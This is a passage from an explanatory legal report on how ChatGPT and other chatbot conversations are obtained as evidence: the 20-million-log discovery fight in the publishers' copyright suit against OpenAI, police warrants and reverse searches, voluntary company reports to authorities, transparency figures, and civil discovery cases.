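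Wang held on 3 December that every conversation in the sample was relevant. Those that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for unrelated purposes. This reasoning allows broad discovery, because almost any conversation is evidence of how people use a chatbot. OpenAI had contributed to this result by relying on general patterns of use. It argued that this kind of relevance could justify disclosing statistics about the conversations but not their text.

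The main issue was then proportionality, which requires a judge to weigh the value of evidence against the burden of producing it. Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were "sincere", but thought three safeguards addressed them. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists these as the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the logs were also designated "attorneys' eyes only", which normally bars the parties' own staff from seeing material.

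OpenAI relied heavily on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision about wiretapped phone calls. In that case, a federal appeals court faulted a trial judge for ordering disclosure of thousands of recordings, involving hundreds of innocent people, without first limiting the order to relevant calls. The court also held that a protective order was not enough, because it would not prevent the initial disclosure.

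On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* explains that he thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. He also found no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

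The distinction between wiretaps and ChatGPT logs is sound but limited. A wiretap captures words that neither speaker meant a third person to hear, whereas ChatGPT has to receive a prompt to answer it. Yet people who disclose something to OpenAI have not chosen to disclose it to a newspaper's lawyers. Stein was also reviewing Wang's decision under a lenient standard. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Another judge could therefore order a narrower search in a similar case without contradicting him.

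In *Nichols v. Noom*, a 2021 case in the same district about a weight-loss app, a magistrate judge limited the production of users' chats to relevant ones found using search terms. Wang distinguished the case because all 20 million ChatGPT logs were relevant, at least to OpenAI's defence.

### What de-identification removes

OpenAI's de-identification process targets names, contact information and numbers such as account identifiers. The company says the process is not designed to remove private information that does not identify anyone by itself, such as medical details, source code or a trading strategy.

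Together, such details can still reveal the author. Suppose someone asks for help with a custody dispute and mentions being the only vet in a small coastal town, with twins and a recent cancer diagnosis. Software could remove the name, phone number and street address but leave those details in place. People from the town would recognise the writer. Other readers might need only a search engine to find the writer's name and connect it to the diagnosis.

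OpenAI's brief cites a well-known failure of de-identification. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. A ChatGPT conversation may contain more personal detail than a string of searches. But AOL released its data to the public, whereas the ChatGPT sample went to lawyers and experts whom the court can punish for misusing it. Users' privacy therefore depends on both de-identification and the protective order, since a leak would expose whatever the software had left in.

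Removing more text reduces that risk but can ruin the evidence. When OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, an AI redaction tool had made more than 19 billion deletions, nearly 1,000 per conversation on average. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the fact-gathering period ended. The News Plaintiffs said that some of their names and web domains were still missing and that this made it harder to search for their articles. A redaction tool cannot easily distinguish the name of a newspaper that matters to the case from the name of an employer that would identify a user.

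### Users who were not parties

The people who wrote the conversations had no practical way to object to their disclosure. Nobody asked them individually, and most could not have known whether the sample included them. Any single conversation was unlikely to be selected, but if the chance were one in 1,000, a person with 1,000 conversations in the pool would have a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

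At least one outsider moved to intervene after the preservation order, complaining of "overreaching into the private affairs of third parties with no stake in this litigation". Wang denied the motion on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the privacy complaint had merit. In June 2025 the court also rejected a broader challenge (Ars Technica, *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, 2025).

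OpenAI spoke for its users, who were absent from the case. But it also had its own reasons to limit disclosure, since the logs might prove the case against it, so its opponents could dismiss its privacy arguments as self-serving. An appeals court warned in 1987 that protecting absent people "rests heavily upon the shoulders of the trial judge". A judge could share that responsibility by appointing an independent lawyer to argue for the users, or by having a neutral expert search the conversations before either side reads them.

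The Times could defend its own conversations in a way that ChatGPT users could not. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the newspaper had called a demand for 82,150 of its own logs disproportionate. The Times had also invoked the privilege that protects reporters' confidential material, and Wang declined to order production. The two requests were not identical, but the Times knew which logs were at stake and could claim a privilege before anyone read them, while a user whose conversation repeated a lawyer's advice had no chance to do so.

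If users could withdraw their logs, the publishers could lose evidence they needed, because the people with the most reason to refuse might include those who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall. Deletion raises the same problem, since users delete a conversation about a divorce the same way they delete a copied news article, and nobody can tell the two apart without examining the text.

### The dispute over lost logs

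*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the publishers began asking the court to penalise OpenAI and demanded that the company retrieve potentially millions of deleted chats. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, but she postponed a decision on penalties (*New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). This raised the total to 108 million, more than five times the 20 million that she had counted in December as a safeguard for users' privacy.

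The publishers filed a full motion for sanctions on 9 July 2026, alleging *spoliation*, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. They say OpenAI erased billions of consumer conversations and nearly all its API logs after the Times sued, and kept deleting data after Wang's order of 13 May. They also say it lost about 5% of the conversations chosen for the sample and replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 conversations because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say 10% of the sample was replaced, although the 5% and the 731,402 together come to slightly less than 9%.

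The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search conversations. Under an internal programme called Project Giraffe, OpenAI had assembled two collections of de-identified logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, to study how often its models repeated copyrighted text. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, testified about them in April 2026. These collections do not by themselves make OpenAI's statements about its full archive false, because searching a prepared collection is much easier than searching tens of billions of compressed conversations. But they make it harder to explain why the publishers spent months negotiating a new sample before learning what the existing ones contained. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the larger collection had been available for the publishers to inspect since April 2025.

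The most serious allegation is that OpenAI considered complying with the preservation order and then took no steps to do so. The publishers read Monaco's testimony as an admission of this, but outsiders cannot judge because his answers are blacked out in the public version. OpenAI had told the court in June 2025 that it was preserving new text prompts and outputs. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether" it had complied.

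The available penalties depend on what the publishers can prove. If OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps to preserve data that nobody can restore or replace, and the loss harmed the publishers, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The court can tell jurors that they may or must presume the lost data was unfavourable to OpenAI only if it finds that the company intended to deprive its opponents of the evidence. Violating a court order can bring separate penalties, and the publishers argue that negligence is enough for these.

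The plaintiffs want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, while still letting the plaintiffs use them for limited purposes. They also want a finding, binding on the jury, that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" use and reproduction of their work. That penalty would settle much of what the sample was meant to measure. It would be fair if OpenAI had destroyed the best evidence against itself, but severe if the missing conversations were much like the surviving ones.

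In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case. The company filed its formal opposition on 14 August. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), it argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and presented routine discovery practices as misconduct.

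## How police and prosecutors obtain conversations

Police often read chat logs on the user's phone, sometimes with permission instead of a warrant, without contacting the company that stores them. They can also demand a copy from the company. In one case, federal agents knew what a ChatGPT user had typed but not who he was, and obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records of his account. Companies have also reported conversations to the police without being asked.

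### Searching the user's phone

Many of the logs in criminal cases come from suspects who let officers look through their phones. Michael Price, litigation director at the Fourth Amendment Center of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), told The Washington Post that police ask people to open their phones during questioning or after an arrest, and that "most people consent" (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). Ryan Schaefer, the student in the Missouri car park case, consented.

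The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A search by consent is lawful if the person agrees freely, and officers do not have to tell the person they can refuse. Someone who consents to a phone search may not think about how much the phone gives access to. If the user is logged in to ChatGPT, an officer can scroll through conversations going back years, even though they are stored on OpenAI's servers.

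Police generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to search a device without the user's consent. This applies even to the phone of someone they have just arrested. The owner usually learns of the search when officers take the device. Prosecutors in a fraud investigation used a broader warrant to obtain Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude from his devices, so they did not need to ask Anthropic for them.

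### Demands to the provider

Investigators can obtain conversations from the provider even when they cannot unlock a phone, or before the suspect knows about the investigation. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main federal law on demands to providers. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains, the Act requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the information the government wants.

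The main distinction is between content (prompts, outputs and uploaded files) and account data (such as a name, email address and payment details). OpenAI (2026) discloses content to US police only under a warrant or its equivalent, but accepts a subpoena for account data. It also requires the demand to identify the account unambiguously and specify a time period.

OpenAI's rule is stricter than the text of the Act, which lets the government use a subpoena for some content more than 180 days old. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the content of emails, even where the Act doesn't require one. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that technology companies have commonly insisted on warrants since then. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy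 more ambiguous because it asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which of these the company requires for a conversation.

Investigators can also ask OpenAI, without a judge's approval, to preserve a user's data while they prepare a warrant. OpenAI keeps the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators request an extension. It promises to tell the user about a preservation request only "when circumstances warrant", so someone could delete a chat without knowing that the company had already saved a copy for the police.

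OpenAI's policy is to notify users of demands for their data before disclosing it, unless the law prohibits notice. If a court imposes a nondisclosure order, OpenAI notifies the user after the order expires. The company may also withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, for example if notice could put someone in danger.

Advance notice gives a user the chance to object. In June 2026, lawyers for Richard Kim, a former chief executive charged with defrauding investors, asked a New York judge to block a demand for his ChatGPT records. They argued that the demand was too broad, had the wrong dates and would reveal his communications with them (Lee, 2026, *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*). Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. She then refused to block the warrant but left Kim free to claim privilege over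 specific items later (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*). Without advance notice, a suspect would have to rely on the company to object.

Police outside the United States face extra steps to obtain conversations from OpenAI. Its Irish company, which serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law. Foreign investigators generally have to go through the Irish authorities, though the company may sometimes accept a foreign order directly. The US company also accepts some foreign demands directly and sends other requesters through government channels.

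### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act covers two kinds of provider. An *electronic communication service*, such as an email company, lets people send and receive messages. A *remote computing service*, such as a cloud storage company, offers computer storage or processing to the public. A chatbot user writes to the company's own software rather than to another person, so the conversation may not be the kind of communication Congress had in mind when it passed the Act in 1986.

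Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies fall into at least one of the categories, and possibly both. She draws on the surveillance-law experts Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who contend that a prompt counts as the content of an electronic communication even if no second person is involved. She adds that courts have accepted for more than 20 years that people exchange electronic communications with the websites they visit, although only a computer is at the other end. Lawyers on a panel reported by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought that many chatbots probably fit both categories.

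The government appears to share this view. The agent's affidavit for the first known federal warrant to OpenAI cited the Act's provisions on both kinds of provider. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants, so the citations are weak evidence of a considered position.

A company that uses chats to choose advertisements, or perhaps to train models, might fall outside the Act's rules for remote computing services. Those rules protect content only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and is not authorised to access it for other services. The Act would then protect the company's chats only if they fell under its rules for communication services, which define "storage" narrowly.

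If neither set of rules applied, the main legal barrier to police access would be the Fourth Amendment. Providers would also be free of the Act's general ban, described in Colorado Lawyer, on voluntarily disclosing content. Company policies would still matter, but a company can change its policy much more easily than Congress can change a statute.

### What the Fourth Amendment protects

Under the *third-party doctrine*, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else, so the government can obtain it from the recipient without a warrant. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which concerned cheques and deposit slips held by a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which concerned the numbers a person dialled. Applied literally, it would leave every chat log unprotected, because users must send their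 prompts to the provider to get an answer. Damien Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, suggests in Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) that police could also argue that people have no privacy interest in chats used to train AI.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that the records revealed intimate details of a person's life, and that the suspect had not truly shared them because a phone creates them automatically.

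Chat logs easily meet the first of these conditions. The second is harder to meet because typing a question is a deliberate act. A government lawyer could have read *Carpenter* as covering data that phones generate automatically but not words that people choose to send.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) made that reading much weaker. In 2019, a man stole $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, and police had no suspect. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to search its users' location records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed these to nine and received two hours of their movements, then narrowed the nine to three. Google named those three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

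On 29 June 2026 the Court held that the police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's data. It rejected the government's arguments that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his movements by turning on an optional feature. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that nearly everything on a phone requires some such choice, and that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared location histories to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

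A chat log is more like an email or a document than a location history is, because the user wrote half of it. But the Court's decision in *Chatrie* concerned only location data. Suarez and Mieczkowski advise defence lawyers to combine *Chatrie* with *Warshak*, which protects the content of stored messages but binds federal courts in only four states.

The government can still argue that chatbot users share their prompts with the company. In *Chatrie*, the Court described sharing "in the normal sense" as wanting a third party to see or use the information, and a chatbot user does want the company's system to use the prompt, even if the user would not want an employee to read it. Judge Stein's ruling in the copyright case supports this argument, though he was deciding a discovery dispute and ruled before *Chatrie*. But the Court's comparison with documents would be hard to maintain if using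 a company's software were enough to lose protection.

State courts have split on the privacy of search queries, the nearest precedent for AI conversations. Colorado's Supreme Court held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that people have a privacy interest in their Google searches under the state constitution. It also required particular care with warrants for those searches, because they affect free expression. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reached the opposite result on privacy in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), according to William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory for defence lawyers, urges them to challenge rulings like Pennsylvania's and argues that AI prompts deserve the same protection as searches.

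As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. Perkins Coie described a panel that warned that a court might find less privacy where a user relies on AI agents or plug-ins that pass data to several companies.

Such a decision might change little in ordinary investigations, since police already tend to get warrants for content. It would matter more if police used a subpoena, or if a warrant was too broad. Even then, a court might admit the evidence. The trial judge in *Chatrie* thought the geofence warrant was unconstitutional but allowed the data because officers had relied on it in good faith. The Supreme Court left both the warrant's validity and the good-faith issue to the appeals court.

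### From a prompt to a user

In a *reverse search*, investigators start with a prompt or search term and ask the provider who entered it. The first known example involving a chatbot came in *United States v. Hoehner*, a Maine case. Homeland Security Investigations agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. They had an online username, and the administrator had told an undercover agent in a chat about using ChatGPT and shared some of the results.

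The exchanges were innocuous. In one, the administrator had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. In another, ChatGPT had produced part of a humorous poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. The text was unusual enough to point to one account.

In September 2025 the agents obtained a warrant that described the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, entered around 18 April, and by ChatGPT's responses. It required OpenAI to provide names, account credentials, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for April, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government also sought the user's other conversations and payment data, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), which draws on the original report, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First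 Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025). OpenAI apparently returned an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

It is unclear how much the spreadsheet helped. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the government did not ask for identifying information because it believed it already knew who the man was. The warrant did ask for that information, but it is plausible that the government believed it knew his identity. The suspect had told the undercover agent where he had lived, that he worked for a military base and that he was too overweight to join the military. Agents checked the last detail with military recruiters and used the clues to find a 36-year-old man who had worked on a US air base in Germany.

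Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. It sought whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses, so it was unlikely to expose an innocent person. By contrast, a demand for everyone who searched for a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. She worries that a company able to find one account from its text could probably also list the accounts that entered a more common prompt. OpenAI's requirement that a demand identify the account unambiguously seems to rule out such a list, but nobody outside the company knows how it would apply the rule.

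No broader reverse demand for chats was publicly known by July 2026, when Suarez and Mieczkowski wrote that the known demands targeted particular suspects. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but it already knew whose account it wanted.

Google's experience suggests that such demands could increase quickly. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Google has also resisted some demands about searches. In 2023 the Justice Department wanted to identify hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant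 Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026).

Courts disagree about whether any warrant can authorise a search of this kind. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that a geofence warrant was a *general warrant*, an open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment prohibits. In *Chatrie*, Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled against the last two steps of the search because the officers themselves chose whose movements and names to obtain. A demand for everyone who entered a certain prompt would face the same objection if the police could then pick which users to identify.

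### Reports that companies volunteer

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that reports a user on its own initiative generally needs no warrant. But the Stored Communications Act, where it applies, forbids providers from voluntarily disclosing the content of conversations, with exceptions. One exception lets a provider disclose content to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury.

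OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger and sends those it flags to human reviewers. In an April 2026 blog post, quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck, the company said reviewers refer a user to the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This threshold does not cover a user who threatens only self-harm. OpenAI's promise of advance notice applies to government demands, so a user it reports may first learn of the report from the police.

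One such report led to the conviction of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida. From March 2026 he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend, and one plan was to wait beside her car after volleyball practice. "If I can't have her, no one can," he wrote, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OpenAI reported the messages to the FBI, which notified local police in May.

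The police identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous texts. They charged him with stalking and making electronic threats, relying on both the texts and the chats, and said the chats made the threats more credible. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation. The public account does not include the date OpenAI first noticed the conversations, so it is impossible to tell how much of the two-month delay was due to the company.

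OpenAI also alerted the FBI to a man in Espírito Santo, Brazil, who told ChatGPT he wanted to hire a hit man to kill him and his eight-year-old son. The FBI informed the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him. The OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026) credits the alert with preventing potential harm. That may be right, but the arrest makes it impossible to know whether he would have acted.

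In April 2026, an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The FBI had alerted the French authorities. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond questioning an AI. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities hospitalised him against his will.

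OpenAI's most criticised decision was not to tell Canadian police about the conversations of a person later accused of a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the person's account. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised. Lowering the threshold for reporting users might have brought the account to police attention, but it would also send officers to the homes of more people like the man in Strasbourg. OpenAI will not say how many users it has reported, so outsiders cannot judge how often its reports are false alarms.

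After the shootings in Canada and at Florida State University, OpenAI said it would be more proactive about alerting the authorities. Victims' families have sued the company over both attacks. In the Florida litigation, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a court disagrees, companies may decide that the law requires them to report. Florida's government has also sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation into it.

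### The published figures

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests every six months. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives only the number of requests received, not how many led to disclosure.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13; disclosed for 17 accounts | 57; disclosed for 114 accounts | 1; disclosed for 1 account |
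| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75; disclosed for 84 accounts | 224; disclosed for 307 accounts | 10; disclosed for 1 account |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2; provided data for both | 20; provided data for 7 | 0 |

OpenAI reported disclosing content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, up from 17 a year earlier. Requests for content almost doubled in the next six months. These numbers are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

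The table leaves out most of the other routes, including phone searches. Its emergency column counts requests from the authorities but not reports that a company volunteered. OpenAI reports national security demands separately and only as a range, which was 0 to 249 in the second half of 2025.

Federal law requires companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to police. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than 800 for every government request for content. A report may concern an uploaded image rather than anything the user wrote, so the total doesn't show how many conversations reached the police.

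## Obtaining an opponent's chats in a civil case

In a civil lawsuit, a party who wants an opponent's chatbot conversations usually has to request them from the opponent. A private litigant cannot get a warrant, and federal law probably prevents the provider from handing over what its users wrote. The opponent therefore often searches the chats and decides what to disclose, despite having the most to lose from them.

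### Asking for the conversations

In federal court, a party seeks an opponent's chats through a *request for production*, a written list of the documents and data it wants. The recipient normally has 30 days to respond, and must explain any objection and say whether it is withholding anything because of that objection. If the lawyers cannot agree, the requesting party can ask the judge to compel production. State courts have similar procedures.

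A lawyer may not know whether the opponent uses a chatbot. *From Novelty to Evidence*, a guide for litigators by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, advises asking about this first, in written questions or during testimony under oath. The lawyer can then limit the request to specific dates, topics and services.

A demand for someone's entire chatbot history invites objections that it is irrelevant, too broad and an invasion of privacy. If a driver sues over a back injury from a crash, the defendant has a good claim to see what the driver has told ChatGPT about his pain since then, but a weak claim to see his questions about his marriage unless he also says the injury harmed it. In California, where the state constitution protects privacy, the judge weighs the seriousness of the intrusion against the other side's need for the evidence.

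If the parties disagree about particular conversations, the judge can read them privately (*in camera* review) and decide which ones the other side may see. This is practical for a few dozen exchanges but hardly for years of daily use. A protective order can limit who reads the rest, but if a lawyer attaches a conversation to a court filing, the public can normally read it unless the judge seals the filing.

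Narrowing a request by search term can remove the context. A search for "back pain" might find one prompt and miss an earlier one in which the driver said he was asking for his brother. Requesting every conversation that contains a match in full would avoid this but give the driver somewhat less privacy.

Tyson & Mendes also suggest having the opponent paste a prompt into the chatbot asking it to audit its own records. Their sample prompt asks for a dated list of every conversation about the accident, the injuries or the lawsuit, with the chatbot's replies summarised in a few bullet points. This would produce a new AI output, not the log itself, and the model could overlook conversations or make them up, even though the sample includes the instruction "Do not invent timestamps or content." The sample also asks for conversations about communications with lawyers, some of which may be privileged.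 Exporting the history and searching the file with ordinary software would be more reliable.

Some requests seek chats that an opponent used to prepare the case. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* identifies *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the Michigan employment case, as the first to raise the question of whether a litigant without a lawyer must disclose ChatGPT conversations. These requests face objections based on work product protection as well as the usual ones.

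### Why the request goes to the user

The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing content has exceptions, such as user consent, but none for civil subpoenas. Colorado Lawyer concludes the Act probably protects ChatGPT conversations from these subpoenas. Tyson & Mendes notes that courts have used the Act to block civil demands for private messages held by other services.

This depends on whether the Act covers chatbots, which courts have not settled. Pfefferkorn argued that the Act covers them to show that police need a warrant, but her reasoning would also help users in civil cases. She counts both prompts and outputs as content, so under her reading a litigant could not get around the Act by asking the provider only for ChatGPT's outputs. The ban does not stop a provider from giving account data, such as login times, to a private party.

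Users cannot rely on the Act to withhold their own chats. A judge can order them to export a log, and some courts have ordered people to consent to disclosure by a provider. OpenAI (2026) tells civil litigants that it will produce information only as the law permits and will notify users first where legally possible and appropriate.

In June 2026, in *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state judge Rhonda Fischer blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the prompts of a litigant who had no lawyer. According to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*, the court found that people can reasonably expect some privacy when they use AI tools, even if they know a company is storing what they type. Judge Stein had given that expectation much less weight in the copyright case. According to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026), Fischer also treated the logs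 as work product, so her decision may not help someone whose chats are unrelated to preparing a lawsuit.

Two months earlier, a California judge reached the opposite result in a case against OpenAI. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him to harass her. She had learned from a screenshot that one of his conversations was titled "Violence list expansion". Her lawyers at Edelson PC asked for his complete logs in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) so that she could assess the danger, and argued that she had no other way to get them. On 13 April, four days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her legal team copies by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

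The man was not a party to the case. The application did not mention the Stored Communications Act, whose emergency exception allows disclosure to the authorities but not to a private person's lawyers. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the order is hard to reconcile with it. Kahn issued the order at an emergency hearing, so it is a weak precedent for ordinary lawsuits.

### A teenager's ChatGPT history

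R.K.C., a Florida boy known in court papers only by his initials, sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, when he was 12 or 13. He claimed that their apps were addictive by design and had caused him sleep deprivation and suicidal thoughts, according to Quartz's *Florida teen drops Meta social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). His case was to be a *bellwether*, a test trial that helps the parties judge what similar claims are worth. The first such trial ended in March 2026 with a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google, according to Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial*.

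Defence lawyers put a boy's conversations with ChatGPT on the public record. In October 2024, when he was 14 and the lawsuit was already under way, he wrote, "My dad Said that I'm will get a settlement worth of 1million dollar". His father had also asked what would make him happy if this didn't. The boy asked ChatGPT what his father meant.

A defence lawyer could use this to suggest that the family was thinking about money. But it also shows that the boy's father thought his son was so unhappy that even a million dollars might not help, which fits the boy's claim. The boy's spelling and puzzlement make it unlikely that he was writing for a jury.

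Defendants in these cases have a broader reason to want such conversations. To win damages, a plaintiff must show that the apps caused the harm, and the companies can point to other causes. In April 2026 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles cases, refused to exclude evidence of other possible causes of one plaintiff's harm, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Under that approach, almost anything a teenager has told a chatbot about family, school or past trauma could be relevant. Even a therapist's notes can lose their privilege when the patient sues over the condition described in them.

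R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube on confidential terms. On 22 July 2026, five days before jury selection was due to begin, he dropped his claim against Meta, which said it had paid him nothing. His lawyers' reasons included the strain of a long trial. One of them, Mike Morgan, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that the logs had "no bearing" on how the case ended. He also said a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would keep from a therapist, without realising they could end up in a defence expert's report.

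### Questions about a deleted email

In the Michigan case, a tyre company sued a former salesman in 2025, alleging that he had solicited its customers after joining a competitor. He denied electronically signing a non-compete agreement. After several months of discovery, his lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices.

The search found a ChatGPT conversation from after the lawsuit began. The salesman had written, "I deleted a email a year ago from my yahoo account," and asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve it. He then asked, "So even with a court ordered subpoena yahoo cannot retrieve the deleted email?" The company argued that he had tampered with evidence and that the questions undermined his denial.

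The quoted messages show that he knew of a deleted email and was interested in whether a court could obtain it. They don't show what the email said, and the conversation doesn't prove that he destroyed evidence during the case. He wrote that he had deleted the email a year earlier, which may have been before the company sued. In August 2026 the judge called his conduct "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information. She ordered him to pay the company's legal fees for the extra work this had caused, with the amount still to be set, and allowed the lawsuit to continue with more discovery.

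### The chats that Krafton's chief executive deleted

Changhan Kim, chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, admitted at a Delaware trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. Krafton had bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. It also promised that the studio's founders and chief executive would keep operational control. By May 2025, Krafton was forecasting an extra payment of $191.8 million if a new game came out that August as planned.

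Vice Chancellor Will (2026) wrote in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that on 2 June a colleague warned Kim that firing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT. He later deleted that conversation, but he had told his colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that according to ChatGPT the payment would be hard to cancel.

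Kim also asked ChatGPT what to do if Krafton could not negotiate a lower payment, and shared the strategy it gave him with another executive. One suggestion was to lock down the studio's access to Steam, where it planned to publish the game. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month and then fired the three leaders, saying they intended to release the game too early. She held that Krafton's later justifications for the firings were pretexts, and reinstated the studio's chief executive.

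The judge could reconstruct much of this because Kim had passed ChatGPT's advice on to colleagues, whose copies survived. A lawyer who suspects that an opponent has deleted a conversation can therefore ask for emails and messages that mention it.

### The duty to preserve chats

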